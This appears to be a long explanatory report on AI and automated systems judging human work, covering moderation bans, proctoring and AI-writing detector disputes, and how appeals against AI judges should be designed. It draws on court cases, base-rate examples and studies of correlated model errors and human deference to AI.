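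Account bans have become the main grievance. In July 2025 the BBC reported on three people whom Instagram had permanently banned after accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Instagram restored the accounts soon after the BBC raised the cases with Meta's press office. One of the three, a student in London, had started earning money from commissions through his page. More than 27,000 people had signed a petition that blamed Meta's AI and its appeal process. Meta admitted wrongly suspending some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

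A petition can't show how often such bans are wrong, and neither can Appeals Centre Europe's files, because the Centre has reviewed so few of the bans. But many users want their bans reviewed. The Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 by March 2026. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* notes that the Board, which Meta set up to review some of its decisions, will examine for the first time how the company disables accounts.

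Creators also struggle to find out whether a machine judged them. In autumn 2025 YouTube labelled several tutorials harmful or dangerous and removed them. They showed how to install Windows 11 on computers that Microsoft doesn't support. Rich White, who runs the channel CyberCPU Tech, suspected that AI had made the decisions, partly because his appeals failed so quickly. YouTube restored the videos and told the technology site Ars Technica that automation had not caused the decisions. Neither White nor his viewers could check this. European creators can look for the answer in the statement of reasons, but X's filings suggest that these statements aren't always reliable.

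Demonetisation is the moderation penalty most like a refused payment, because the video may stay online and attract viewers while its maker earns nothing. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its rule against repetitious videos "inauthentic content" and explained that it covers mass-produced material. A channel that breaks the rule can lose its income from every video. The creator then has to show how they made their work, which may be much harder than showing that one video contains no nudity. Appeals Centre Europe reports that creators lose advertising income or accounts every week, but its breakdown of disputes has no category for payments, so it does not show how often creators win their money back.

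### Does an appeal make a decision seem fairer?

In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment on automated moderation that compared several appeal designs with having no appeal. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy they found the decision, and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved any of the four ratings.

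The text of the appeals suggests why. Some participants used the form as intended and argued that the decision was wrong. Others objected to moderation itself, to letting software do it, or to a platform punishing one person while ignoring others who had done the same thing. An appeal limited to whether one post broke one rule cannot resolve those complaints.

The result suggests that adding an appeal button may not make a company's AI judge more popular. It is much weaker evidence against having appeals, because the experiment measured opinions, and an appeal can correct a mistake without improving anyone's opinion of the system. For example, a photographer who recovers $100 on appeal may still think the AI judge is unfair.

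### From posts to paid work

AI systems that judge human work are likely to make decisions in large volumes, as automated moderation does. An AI judge costs little to run, so a marketplace that adopts one can judge every small task, and even a good judge will then make many mistakes. At TikTok's reported precision, a marketplace that rejected a million submissions would reject 24,000 of them wrongly.

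Most of the workers affected would probably not appeal. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, workers appealed 26 of 125 rejections, or 21%. The platforms in the table received between 0.7 and 9 complaints per 100 actions, although complaining to them is free. Workers who have lost a fee have a stronger reason to complain than someone whose post was removed, so their rate could well be higher. But YouTube's experience in 2020 suggests that a marketplace shouldn't rely on the number of appeals per rejection to detect when its judge gets worse, so it would still need random audits.

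Default rulings could work much better for paid work than they have for social media. Appeals Centre Europe can't restore an account, so a platform loses little by ignoring it. A marketplace that holds $100 in escrow can pay the worker as soon as the payer misses the deadline for sending evidence. That would give the payer a reason to send the order, the files and the AI judge's comments, much as a British construction client has a reason to send its notice on time. An AI payer could avoid a default ruling by sending all of this within seconds, but the worker would still benefit because a reviewer could then decide the case on its merits.

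Reversal rates from content moderation don't carry over to disputes over paid work. A post has no price, so nobody can work out the cost of a wrong removal or how sure the judge should be before it acts. Platforms also write one set of rules for everybody, which users can't negotiate. A freelancer and a client agree on acceptance criteria for one job and may change them later in messages, so a reviewer has to work out what they agreed. An AI that is good at spotting nudity may be poor at interpreting such agreements. The motives also differ, because a platform doesn't save a fee by removing an ordinary post, as a client might by rejecting work.

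The Act may help some freelancers in the EU. A work marketplace that suspends a worker's account for breaking its terms generally owes the worker a statement of reasons. Unless it is a small company, it generally must also offer an internal review and access to an outside body. The Act requires none of this from a client who rejects photographs for having backgrounds that aren't white enough, because the client has only declined to accept the work.

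## What disputes over exam proctoring and AI-writing detectors show

A student flagged by software for possible cheating is in much the same position as a freelancer whose client suspects them of submitting a chatbot's writing. Both have to defend how they did work they have already finished. The student may have more to lose, since a finding of misconduct can end a degree. Courts and appeal boards have published their reasons in a number of these cases, so we can see which evidence decided them.

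### From a score to an accusation

Proctoring software monitors people who take exams at home, using their camera, microphone and computer. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, describes how one widely used product works. Proctorio records loud sounds, head and eye movements, extra faces, copying and pasting, and absences from the room, and the teacher weights each of these. The software also looks for behaviour that differs from the group's average, such as unusual scrolling. It then gives each student a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, a level of 35 or below is low and 60 or above is high. Teachers can change the weights even after the exam, so whether a recording looks suspicious may depend on the settings they choose.

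An AI-writing detector uses only the text as evidence. Early detectors mostly measured how predictable each word was, because chatbots tend to choose likely words. Newer ones are usually models trained on many examples of human and AI writing. Turnitin, a company best known for checking plagiarism, reports a percentage. According to Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, this is the share of the work that the tool classifies with confidence as AI-written. A score of 84% therefore means that the tool attributes 84% of the text to AI, not that the student is 84% likely to have cheated. The tool may be wrong about all of the text it attributes to AI.

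Neither kind of software observes cheating directly. A student who keeps looking to the left may be reading notes or listening to a noise outside, and somebody has to find out which.

### Why most flagged students can be honest

Suppose 1,000 students take an exam, 2% of them cheat, and the software flags 80% of the cheaters and 5% of the honest students. It flags 16 of the 20 cheaters and 49 of the 980 honest students, so 49 of the 65 flagged students did not cheat.

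A professor who knows that the software flags only 5% of honest students might conclude that a flagged student is 95% likely to be guilty. In this example the chance is 25%, because there are 49 honest students for every cheater. The result changes a great deal with the base rate and the software's error rate:

| Cheaters per 1,000 | Share of honest students flagged | Cheaters flagged | Honest students flagged | Honest share of all flags |
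|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| 20 | 1% | 16 | about 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |

For coursework, 2% may be far too low. Turnitin found some AI use in 53.6% of Australian submissions from October 2025 to April 2026, and 10% contained more than 80% AI-written text (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). Turnitin sells a detector, and many courses allow some use of AI, so these figures aren't a cheating rate. But if one essay in ten does break the rules, a flag is much better evidence than in an exam where hardly anyone cheats.

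If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, a student who submits 40 over a degree has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are random. If the detector instead reacts to a particular style of writing, most students will never have a problem, while a few will face repeated accusations. The same could happen to a freelance writer whose clients all use the same detector.

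### 3,190 flags at the California bar exam

California first held its bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, online in October 2020, using software from ExamSoft. The State Bar of California counted 8,920 people who took it remotely. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One*, a human proctor reviewed flagged recordings for anomalies, and then the State Bar conducted its own review. If it still suspected a candidate, it sent a notice inviting a written reply, and then examined the video in more depth.

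| Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 |
| Had their video flagged for review | 3,190 |
| Received a violation notice | 432 |
| Violation affirmed by 8 January 2021 | 47 |
| Still pending on that date | 6 |

The flags covered nearly 36% of the candidates in California's first online bar exam. Staff sent no notice to 86% of the flagged candidates, and the State Bar then cleared most of those who had received one. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* reports that only 1.5% of the flags had led to a finding. Lawyers for the candidates told the ABA Journal that the notices cited eyes intermittently out of view, audio that didn't work, and candidates who weren't at their computers. Many candidates blamed technical faults and didn't know anything was wrong until the notice arrived.

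The 47 findings do not show how many candidates cheated, because the State Bar required "clear and convincing evidence" and may have cleared some who had, and the software may have missed others. The number of investigations also depends heavily on the authority that runs the exam. New York gave 5,150 remote tests that month and investigated 13 candidates, nine of whom it had cleared by the time of Bloomberg Tax's report. California sent notices to candidates at about 19 times New York's investigation rate, and a difference in cheating is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

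Software that flags a third of the people it monitors can still be useful if staff use the flags only to choose which videos to watch, but it would be intolerable if a marketplace held back a worker's fee after every flag.

### Six students who cheated on purpose

To measure how many cheaters Proctorio's software misses, Bergmans and colleagues paid 30 computer science students at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, to take a mock exam under it. They asked six to cheat and five to act nervously, while the other 19 behaved normally. Proctorio flagged none of the 30 as suspicious. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing the students' roles caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student.

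Several of the cheaters ran the exam inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that left their real one free for looking up answers. Others got help through audio calls, and one photographed the questions and sent them to a friend. Laptop cameras showed nothing below the chest, and the reviewers found whole recordings so boring that they skipped to the moments Proctorio had highlighted. Once the researchers knew who had cheated, they tried to design settings that would catch each cheater. For three of the six, no combination of settings put the student in the top fifth of suspicion scores.

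When Motherboard asked Proctorio about the test, a spokesperson pointed to three other studies with larger samples from several disciplines. The objection is reasonable, since there were only six cheaters, they knew a lot about computers, and the researchers had asked them to use technical methods. Software that caught 39% of such cheaters would still miss all six about one time in 20. But software that caught 80%, as in the example above, would almost never do so, so the test is strong evidence against a rate that high for this sort of cheating. A university shouldn't treat a clean proctoring report as proof that a student was honest.

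### Who has to explain the data

In 2021, administrators at Dartmouth's medical school misread computer records and accused students of cheating. The school investigated students on suspicion of opening course materials on Canvas, an online teaching platform, during closed-book exams. Canvas logs when an account opens a page, and administrators took the entries as signs that students had been looking things up. According to EFF, a digital rights group, one confirmed incident had prompted the school to search a whole year of logs. A search that wide is much more likely to turn up coincidences.

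Dartmouth's medical school charged 17 students with cheating. Becker's Hospital Review's *Dartmouth dismisses online cheating allegations against med students* reports that the school dropped seven cases after some students argued that Canvas had created the log entries automatically. A committee recommended expelling three of the remaining ten students and giving the other seven lesser penalties. In June the dean dismissed those charges too and apologised. New Hampshire Public Radio reported that he had received new information from the company that provides Canvas. The school could have asked the company to explain the logs before charging anyone.

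Some of the accused students said they had confessed under pressure, according to the Sun Journal. A business student who sued Yale also alleges that he was pressured to confess. Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* explains that Yale had flagged his exam with the detector GPTZero and later suspended him. These are allegations, but an innocent student might well confess if denying the charge seemed likely to end in expulsion, so a confession made under that pressure can't show that the software was right.

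Robin Pocornie's complaint raised the question of who should explain a fault in the software. Pocornie, a black student at VU Amsterdam, said that Proctorio logged her out several times and that she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face before it would recognise her. She complained about the university to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In December 2022 the Institute found enough evidence to suspect discrimination, because research had shown that facial recognition generally works less well on darker skin. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the Institute gave the university ten weeks to refute the suspicion. The university had not yet said how long other students took to log in, and an external investigation for Proctorio had not been published.

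In October 2023 the Institute ruled that the university had not discriminated against Pocornie. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023), the university showed that her login problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* reports that the Institute did criticise how the university had handled her complaint.

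The ruling concerns one student's experience, so it does not establish that the software recognises everyone equally well. Its treatment of the burden of proof is still useful. The university, unlike Pocornie, could find out how other students' logins had gone, so it had to produce that data once she had shown a good reason for suspicion. A marketplace could apply the same rule when a worker has grounds to think that an AI judge fails one group of people more often.

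### How accurate the detectors are

AI-writing detectors can be much less accurate for people writing in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average the detectors attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. People writing in a second language often use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary, which the detectors treated as a sign of AI writing. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the share of false flags fell to about 12%, so honest students could have reduced their risk of being accused by using ChatGPT.

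Some newer detectors do much better, so the 2023 results don't justify dismissing them all. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one, and found that the best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. But a university needs the error rate of the version it uses, measured on writing like its own students', with a separate rate for those who write in a second language. A tutor at the University of Melbourne told UMSU, the students' union, that detectors put international students at a disadvantage, which is only one person's impression but a good reason to measure the rate.

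Even a perfect detector would leave some disputes open, because it can show at most that a machine produced some of the wording. A student may write an essay alone and then have a chatbot correct the grammar, which some courses allow and others forbid.

### When a score is the main evidence

Universities often state in their written policies that an AI-detection score is not enough to prove misconduct. In May 2024, Australian Catholic University told its staff that Turnitin's result might justify a closer look but must not be the only evidence. Staff did not always comply, according to *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC. A paramedic student received a report that attributed 84% of an essay to AI. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent the same essay without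 the report's highlighting.

Internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for misconduct at the university in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated". It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including any case that relied on Turnitin alone, which it dismissed immediately, and that AI featured in about half of the confirmed breaches. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If every referral that the university didn't dismiss became a confirmed breach, breaches unrelated to AI would make up more than a third of all referrals, but according to the documents only about a tenth of referrals were unrelated to AI. Either the documents' figure for the share of AI cases is too high or a great many of those cases ended in neither a dismissal nor a finding.

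Accusations harmed even students who were later cleared. A nursing student named Madeleine waited six months for her university to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was partly why she didn't get a graduate job. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a judge of the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, annulled Adelphi's finding against Orion Newby, a first-year student who denied using AI to write a history essay. The case against him began with a Turnitin score of 100%. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. Adelphi's academic integrity officer had found against Newby and then rejected his appeal.

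The judge gave several reasons for annulling the finding. The officer had ignored the results from the other detectors. Adelphi had denied Newby the adviser that its own rules promised him, and an appeal to the officer who had made the decision was not meaningful. The professor who reported Newby had also undermined the case by email. He had expected the officer's team to reach its own conclusion, and wrote that their system instead "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again".

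The judge reviewed only whether Adelphi had acted rationally and followed its rules, so the ruling does not establish that Newby wrote the essay unaided. The parents' results are weak evidence, since anybody can try several detectors and submit only the most favourable result. But they were relevant, and a decision-maker who relied on one detector had no good reason to ignore two others. Newby's penalty was a plagiarism workshop. According to Newsday, his family spent a six-figure sum on the case, partly because they feared that a second finding against him could lead to expulsion.

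Other students have won their disputes more recently. Life.ru's *Вуз в Татарстане отчислил дипломницу из-за решения ИИ и поплатился* (2026), a Russian tabloid report based on the news agency RIA Novosti, describes a student whose university expelled her after a checking system wrongly attributed her thesis to AI. Tatarstan's Supreme Court annulled the expulsion. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown in Texas had an F overturned on appeal.

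### Evidence besides the score

The University of Minnesota won its case without relying on a detector. It expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over alleged AI use in an August 2024 exam that allowed course materials but no AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, lists what persuaded the hearing panel: the graders' judgement that an AI had written the answers, irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. Yang had an advocate, presented exhibits and questioned witnesses. A federal court dismissed a related lawsuit in October 2025, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026.

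The procedure in Yang's case was far better than Adelphi's, but part of the evidence has the same weakness as a detector's score. A grader who identifies AI writing by eye may, like a detector, be wrong about unusual students. One faculty member gave the exam questions to an AI program and found its answers comparable to Yang's. This would be stronger evidence if someone had also compared the AI's answers with those of students nobody suspected, because people answering the same question from the same readings often write similar things. The irrelevant sources are better evidence because an outsider can check them.

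References to sources that don't exist are better evidence still, since honest writers rarely invent them. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* (Ali, 2026) reports that such references helped a Dubai university defend a student's dismissal in court. But they can have an innocent explanation. In a Dutch case from the summer of 2026, a marketing student at the University of Groningen admitted that his thesis had false entries in its bibliography, but said ChatGPT had introduced them when he asked it to reorganise the list. He produced an earlier version without the errors.

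The university still found the student guilty of fraud because three sources cited in the main text were missing from the bibliography, and it concluded that these must be invented too. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* reports that the judge searched for the three sources himself and quickly found a suitable match for each. The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, cleared the student of fraud and said a lower mark was the right response to a careless bibliography. Once the student had offered a plausible explanation, the university should have checked it.

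A Maastricht law student also relied on her earlier work and lost. She blamed false details in her references on incomplete notes, a bad internet connection and dyslexia. She handed over the notes, but the judge couldn't find the errors in them. In a third case, a Rotterdam student lost because she had AI compile entire bibliographies and didn't fully declare it, although her course required her to.

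Drafts can therefore help either side. They are most useful if their dates and changes show how the work developed, so students and freelance writers who keep a version history from the start have evidence if a detector flags their work. Universities should be careful about asking for more than drafts and version histories. Australian Catholic University used to ask accused students for their internet search histories, which may reveal a good deal about their health or private lives, but it says it has stopped.

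A student can't answer a claim about a recording without seeing the recording. In *Zaak 2025-159* (2026), a student at Open Universiteit, a Dutch distance-learning university, complained that she hadn't seen the recording of her psychology exam. When the university first raised its suspicions, it had told her she had a right to view the recording, but she hadn't used that right. Under the university's rules, a human reviewer, not the proctoring software, decides whether there was a breach.

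In one case, the recording was strong evidence that a student had help during an exam. Before the exam began, a man's hand appeared on screen and the man asked whether he was in the picture. The student told him that nobody could see him and discussed with him how he should hold his finger. During the exam, she repeatedly looked up to the left, chose an answer and moved on. She first denied that anyone had been there, then said the man was a brother working on the roof, and finally said he was a different brother, aged 13. The appeal board ruled against her in February 2026.

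Eye movements alone would have been poor evidence, but the conversation made clear what they meant. The board also noted that the university could have cancelled the exam without proving fraud, because the student had left part of the room out of her camera scan and put her second camera in the wrong place. A marketplace could also distinguish between failing to meet a requirement and cheating. If a delivery photo leaves out the street number, the payer may reasonably ask for better evidence but shouldn't record the worker as dishonest.

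A teacher can also ask the student to explain the work orally. In a case at Maastricht University, the examiners argued that a student wrote far better than she spoke, and that she couldn't explain the central concepts in her own text. The second argument is much stronger, since many people write a foreign language better than they speak it. Even a good explanation doesn't prove that the student wrote the work, because a student can study an essay that a chatbot wrote.

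In the example of 1,000 students, suppose an examiner questions all 65 who were flagged, and 90% of the cheaters and 10% of the honest students can't explain their answers. That leaves about 14 cheaters and five honest students under suspicion, so the chance that any one of them cheated rises from 25% to roughly 75%. The gain is smaller if the same thing, such as limited English, causes both the flag and the poor answers. A second detector often has this problem because it may react to the same features of the text as the first.

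### How sure the university must be

Whether a 75% chance of guilt is enough depends on the standard of proof. Minnesota's panel asked whether Yang had more likely than not used AI, and a 75% chance would meet that standard. It might not meet the clear and convincing standard that California's State Bar required, and it would fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which the Council of State required in the three Dutch cases.

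As with rejected work, how sure the university should be depends on how much harm each mistake does. If punishing an honest student is nine times as bad as clearing a cheater, the university should be at least 90% sure before it punishes anyone. Courts don't attach numbers to standards of proof, but sending a student to a plagiarism workshop clearly requires less certainty than expelling them. A minor penalty can become serious later, though, if the university counts it as a first offence.

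Judges can apply a demanding standard of proof and still find fraud on inconclusive evidence. In the Maastricht law student's case, the judge had no conclusive evidence and treated fraud as the best explanation, but the best of several explanations can still be doubtful. The finding is easier to defend because the judge checked the student's account against her notes and found that they did not support it.

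In practice, the burden of proof can also shift to the student. Dutch examination boards have to prove fraud, but students at Australian Catholic University said they had to prove their innocence. The Groningen ruling suggests a fair order, in which the university presents specific evidence, the student answers with an explanation that someone can check, and the university then has to check it. Likewise, if a payer says that photographs measure only 800 by 800 pixels and the photographer shows that they measure 3000 by 3000, the payer should have to open the files again.

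Outside reviewers often won't decide these questions afresh. The New York court could annul Adelphi's decision only if it was irrational or broke the university's rules, and the Open Universiteit's appeal board described its role as similarly limited. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, can examine whether a university acted fairly but can't replace its academic judgement. Most students therefore depend on the first hearing to establish the facts.

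Taking a dispute further can also be expensive and public. A University of Twente student won his internal appeal in a ChatGPT case, but the Council of State ruled that the appeal board didn't have to pay his legal costs, according to Waning's *Council of State*. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that a student who sued the University of Michigan in 2026 over discipline for alleged AI use can't do so anonymously.

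### The harm from cheating that nobody catches

Universities have good reasons to look for cheating even if their tools are imperfect. Honest students compete with cheaters for grades, scholarships and jobs, and everyone's degree is worth less if employers can't trust it. Bergmans and colleagues, who found Proctorio nearly useless at catching cheaters, also warn that a diploma becomes essentially worthless without reliable testing. Patients may also suffer if a medical student passes an exam by cheating.

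Proctoring may prevent some cheating that it would fail to detect. In one study Bergmans and colleagues review, average scores in two online courses fell by 10 to 20% after the university introduced proctoring. In another, students without proctoring scored 14% higher and took twice as long. A third group of researchers found a difference of only 3% and argued that anxiety could partly explain lower scores. Most students in the Twente test believed proctoring would deter cheating. Bergmans and colleagues compare proctoring to a placebo, which works only as long as people believe in it. That belief may not last once students share their cheating methods.

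These arguments support investigating flags, but they don't require a university to punish students based on a flag alone. In the example, the oral check lets about two more cheaters escape and spares 44 honest students. The 65 half-hour interviews also take nearly 33 hours. The Melbourne tutor who spoke to UMSU is paid for 30 minutes per essay, and investigations have to fit around the marking.

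Another way to protect honest students is to rely less on detection. The University of Sydney allows AI in some assessments, and Danny Liu, who helped develop the policy, told ABC that the aim is to verify whether students are learning. Bergmans and colleagues suggest having a person watch a small group live, without recording them, which they expect to deter casual cheating about as well as Proctorio does. Similarly, a client who hires a freelancer to write an accurate product description, and doesn't mind who or what wrote it, can check the description and has no reason to run a detector.

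## Who should decide the appeal

In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, an AI judge wrongly rejected 45 of the 900 good ones, or 5%. Suppose all 45 workers appeal. An independent reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time leaves about two of them unpaid, while a copy of the judge that repeats 60% of its own errors leaves 27. The copy does worse because the appeals are all submissions that the judge has already got wrong. On ordinary work, the copy may be just as accurate as the reviewer.

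| Who decides | Good work left unpaid, out of 45 | Ties to the payer | Cost per appeal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same AI | 27 | The payer runs it | Cents | Seconds |
| A different AI | About 13 | Depends on who chooses it | Cents | Seconds |
| A person inside the payer or platform | 2 to 28 | Works for it | About $20 | Minutes to weeks |
| An outside body | About 2 | Few | Often hundreds of dollars | Weeks to months |

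These counts are illustrative. The 13 is for two models whose errors overlap about as much as in one recent set of measurements, and the 28 is for a person who relies heavily on the AI's verdict. The figure for an outside body is for one that examines the work afresh.

### The same AI again

A worker who asks for the same model to judge the work again will often get the same result. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model marked 435 geometry exams four times, and 412 candidates (94.7%) either passed every time or failed every time. A rerun could have changed the result for only the other 23.

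Verdicts on some tasks depend much more on chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that on one test of chatbot answers, the model Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. The result of an appeal to a judge like that is largely random, so a worker with poor photographs has as much reason to appeal as one with good photographs.

The payer could average several runs to reduce random variation, but this would not remove any bias in the model. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models each marked student essays at least three times. On Brazilian exam essays marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average, although all 12 tracked the human marks about equally well. Repeated runs made each model's marks steadier, but not as accurate as a human marker's.

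Rerunning the work on a newer version of the model may change the result for reasons unrelated to the work's quality. Sunkavalli found that version changes moved marks by up to 133 points, so a worker could win an appeal because the company had updated its software, even though someone with equally good work lost the month before. Comparing the model's marks with human marks on 30 to 100 essays, then correcting for the difference, removed most of the error that such a correction can remove. This correction helps every worker, including those who never appeal.

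Rerunning the AI judge makes sense if a file failed to load or the worker adds an explanation, because the judge then has new information and another run costs almost nothing.

### A different AI

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so sending an appeal to another company's model may not correct the original error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that one model repeats another's mistake.

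For appeals, the useful number is the share of the judge's errors that the reviewing AI repeats. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models err together. If both have an error rate of p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), they err together at a rate of p² + ρ × p × (1 − p). Dividing by p gives the share of the judge's errors that the reviewing AI repeats:

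p + ρ × (1 − p)

If p is 5% and the two AIs' errors are unrelated, the reviewing AI repeats 5% of the judge's errors, or about two of the 45. If the correlation between their errors is 0.26, it repeats 30%, or 13 of the 45. At a correlation of 0.36, it repeats 39%, or 18.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on statements known to be true or false, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families.

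This happened partly because the models made so many mistakes that their errors often overlapped by chance. At a 5% error rate, chance explains little of the overlap, so choosing a model from another family should help more if its errors really are less correlated with the first model's. The tests measured wrong acceptances of factual claims, though, so the number of wrong rejections that survive appeal in a photography market may not be exactly 13.

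**Panels of models.** A larger panel doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 independent votes.

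On the first collection of sentences, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the second, the majority was right 77.7% of the time and the best member 84.2%. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time on the first collection, so a worker whose photographs nine AIs have rejected may still have a good case.

The same happened with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. A panel can still help against a particular bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a five-model vote reduced self-preference. For accuracy in general, a marketplace would do better to find the best model for the job than to add more models.

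Who chooses the model also matters. The harshest and most lenient models are 219 points apart, so a payer could keep a promise of review by a different AI and still pick one that rejects nearly everything.

### Does a person catch the mistake?

People often accept what an AI tells them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

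An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers comes closer to an appeal against a rejection. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each teacher an exercise marked 5 out of 10 and attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI. The fair mark was either 8 or 2. When the fair mark was 8, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, their error was 22% larger with the AI label. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no significant difference.

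So the teachers deferred to the AI when it was too harsh, which is the mistake that workers appeal against. The effect was modest, and even with the AI label the teachers corrected about half of the three-point error. But their task was very easy because the sheet showed which of the five answers were correct, while a reviewer deciding whether a background is white enough has no answer key.

Prison staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk reoffend. The staff apparently don't see how often its high-risk ratings prove wrong, though their low rate of disagreement would be reasonable if the system were usually right about low-risk inmates.

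Letting people change a verdict can make decisions worse. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment with 292 people, some of whom could adjust the recommendations they received for a prediction task. They were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was least accurate, and the final decisions were less accurate than when people delegated them completely.

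Reviewers also overrule AI when it is right. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges often override algorithmic recommendations, but that only some of the 62 judges in one study did better than the algorithm. Overrides can also be biased. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites evidence from Kentucky that judges overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants. A marketplace that counted every reversal as a success for human review would miss these mistakes.

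### What helps a reviewer

Agudo and colleagues tested a simple safeguard, asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. They gave 150 people three criminal cases in which the testimony pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. In one case, a supposed AI gave the wrong verdict. On that case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's verdict.

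Most of the benefit disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the AI's verdict and could change their decision. After seeing the verdict, 43.2% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group. A marketplace should therefore record the reviewer's first decision as final, or send a disagreement to another person, instead of asking the reviewer to reconsider.

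If a marketplace's reviewers did no better than the participants who saw the AI's verdict first, 28 of the 45 wrong rejections would stand, one more than if a copy of the judge decided the appeals. If they did as well as the participants who judged before seeing the verdict, 15 would stand. The participants were members of the public deciding on guilt, so these numbers may not apply to trained reviewers looking at photographs.

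People who judge before seeing the AI's verdict are less accurate when the AI is right. In the two cases where the AI's verdict was correct, 63.2% of the people who saw it first got both right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. The AI's mistakes are probably more common among appeals than among ordinary submissions, so hiding its verdict makes more sense in an appeal than in a routine check.

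The effort it takes to disagree with the AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI mistakes when a correction took extra work. A review screen with one button for upholding a rejection and a long form for reversing it would probably also lead reviewers to correct fewer mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such warnings reduce the bias people pick up from AI, so giving reviewers one may be a simple way to help.

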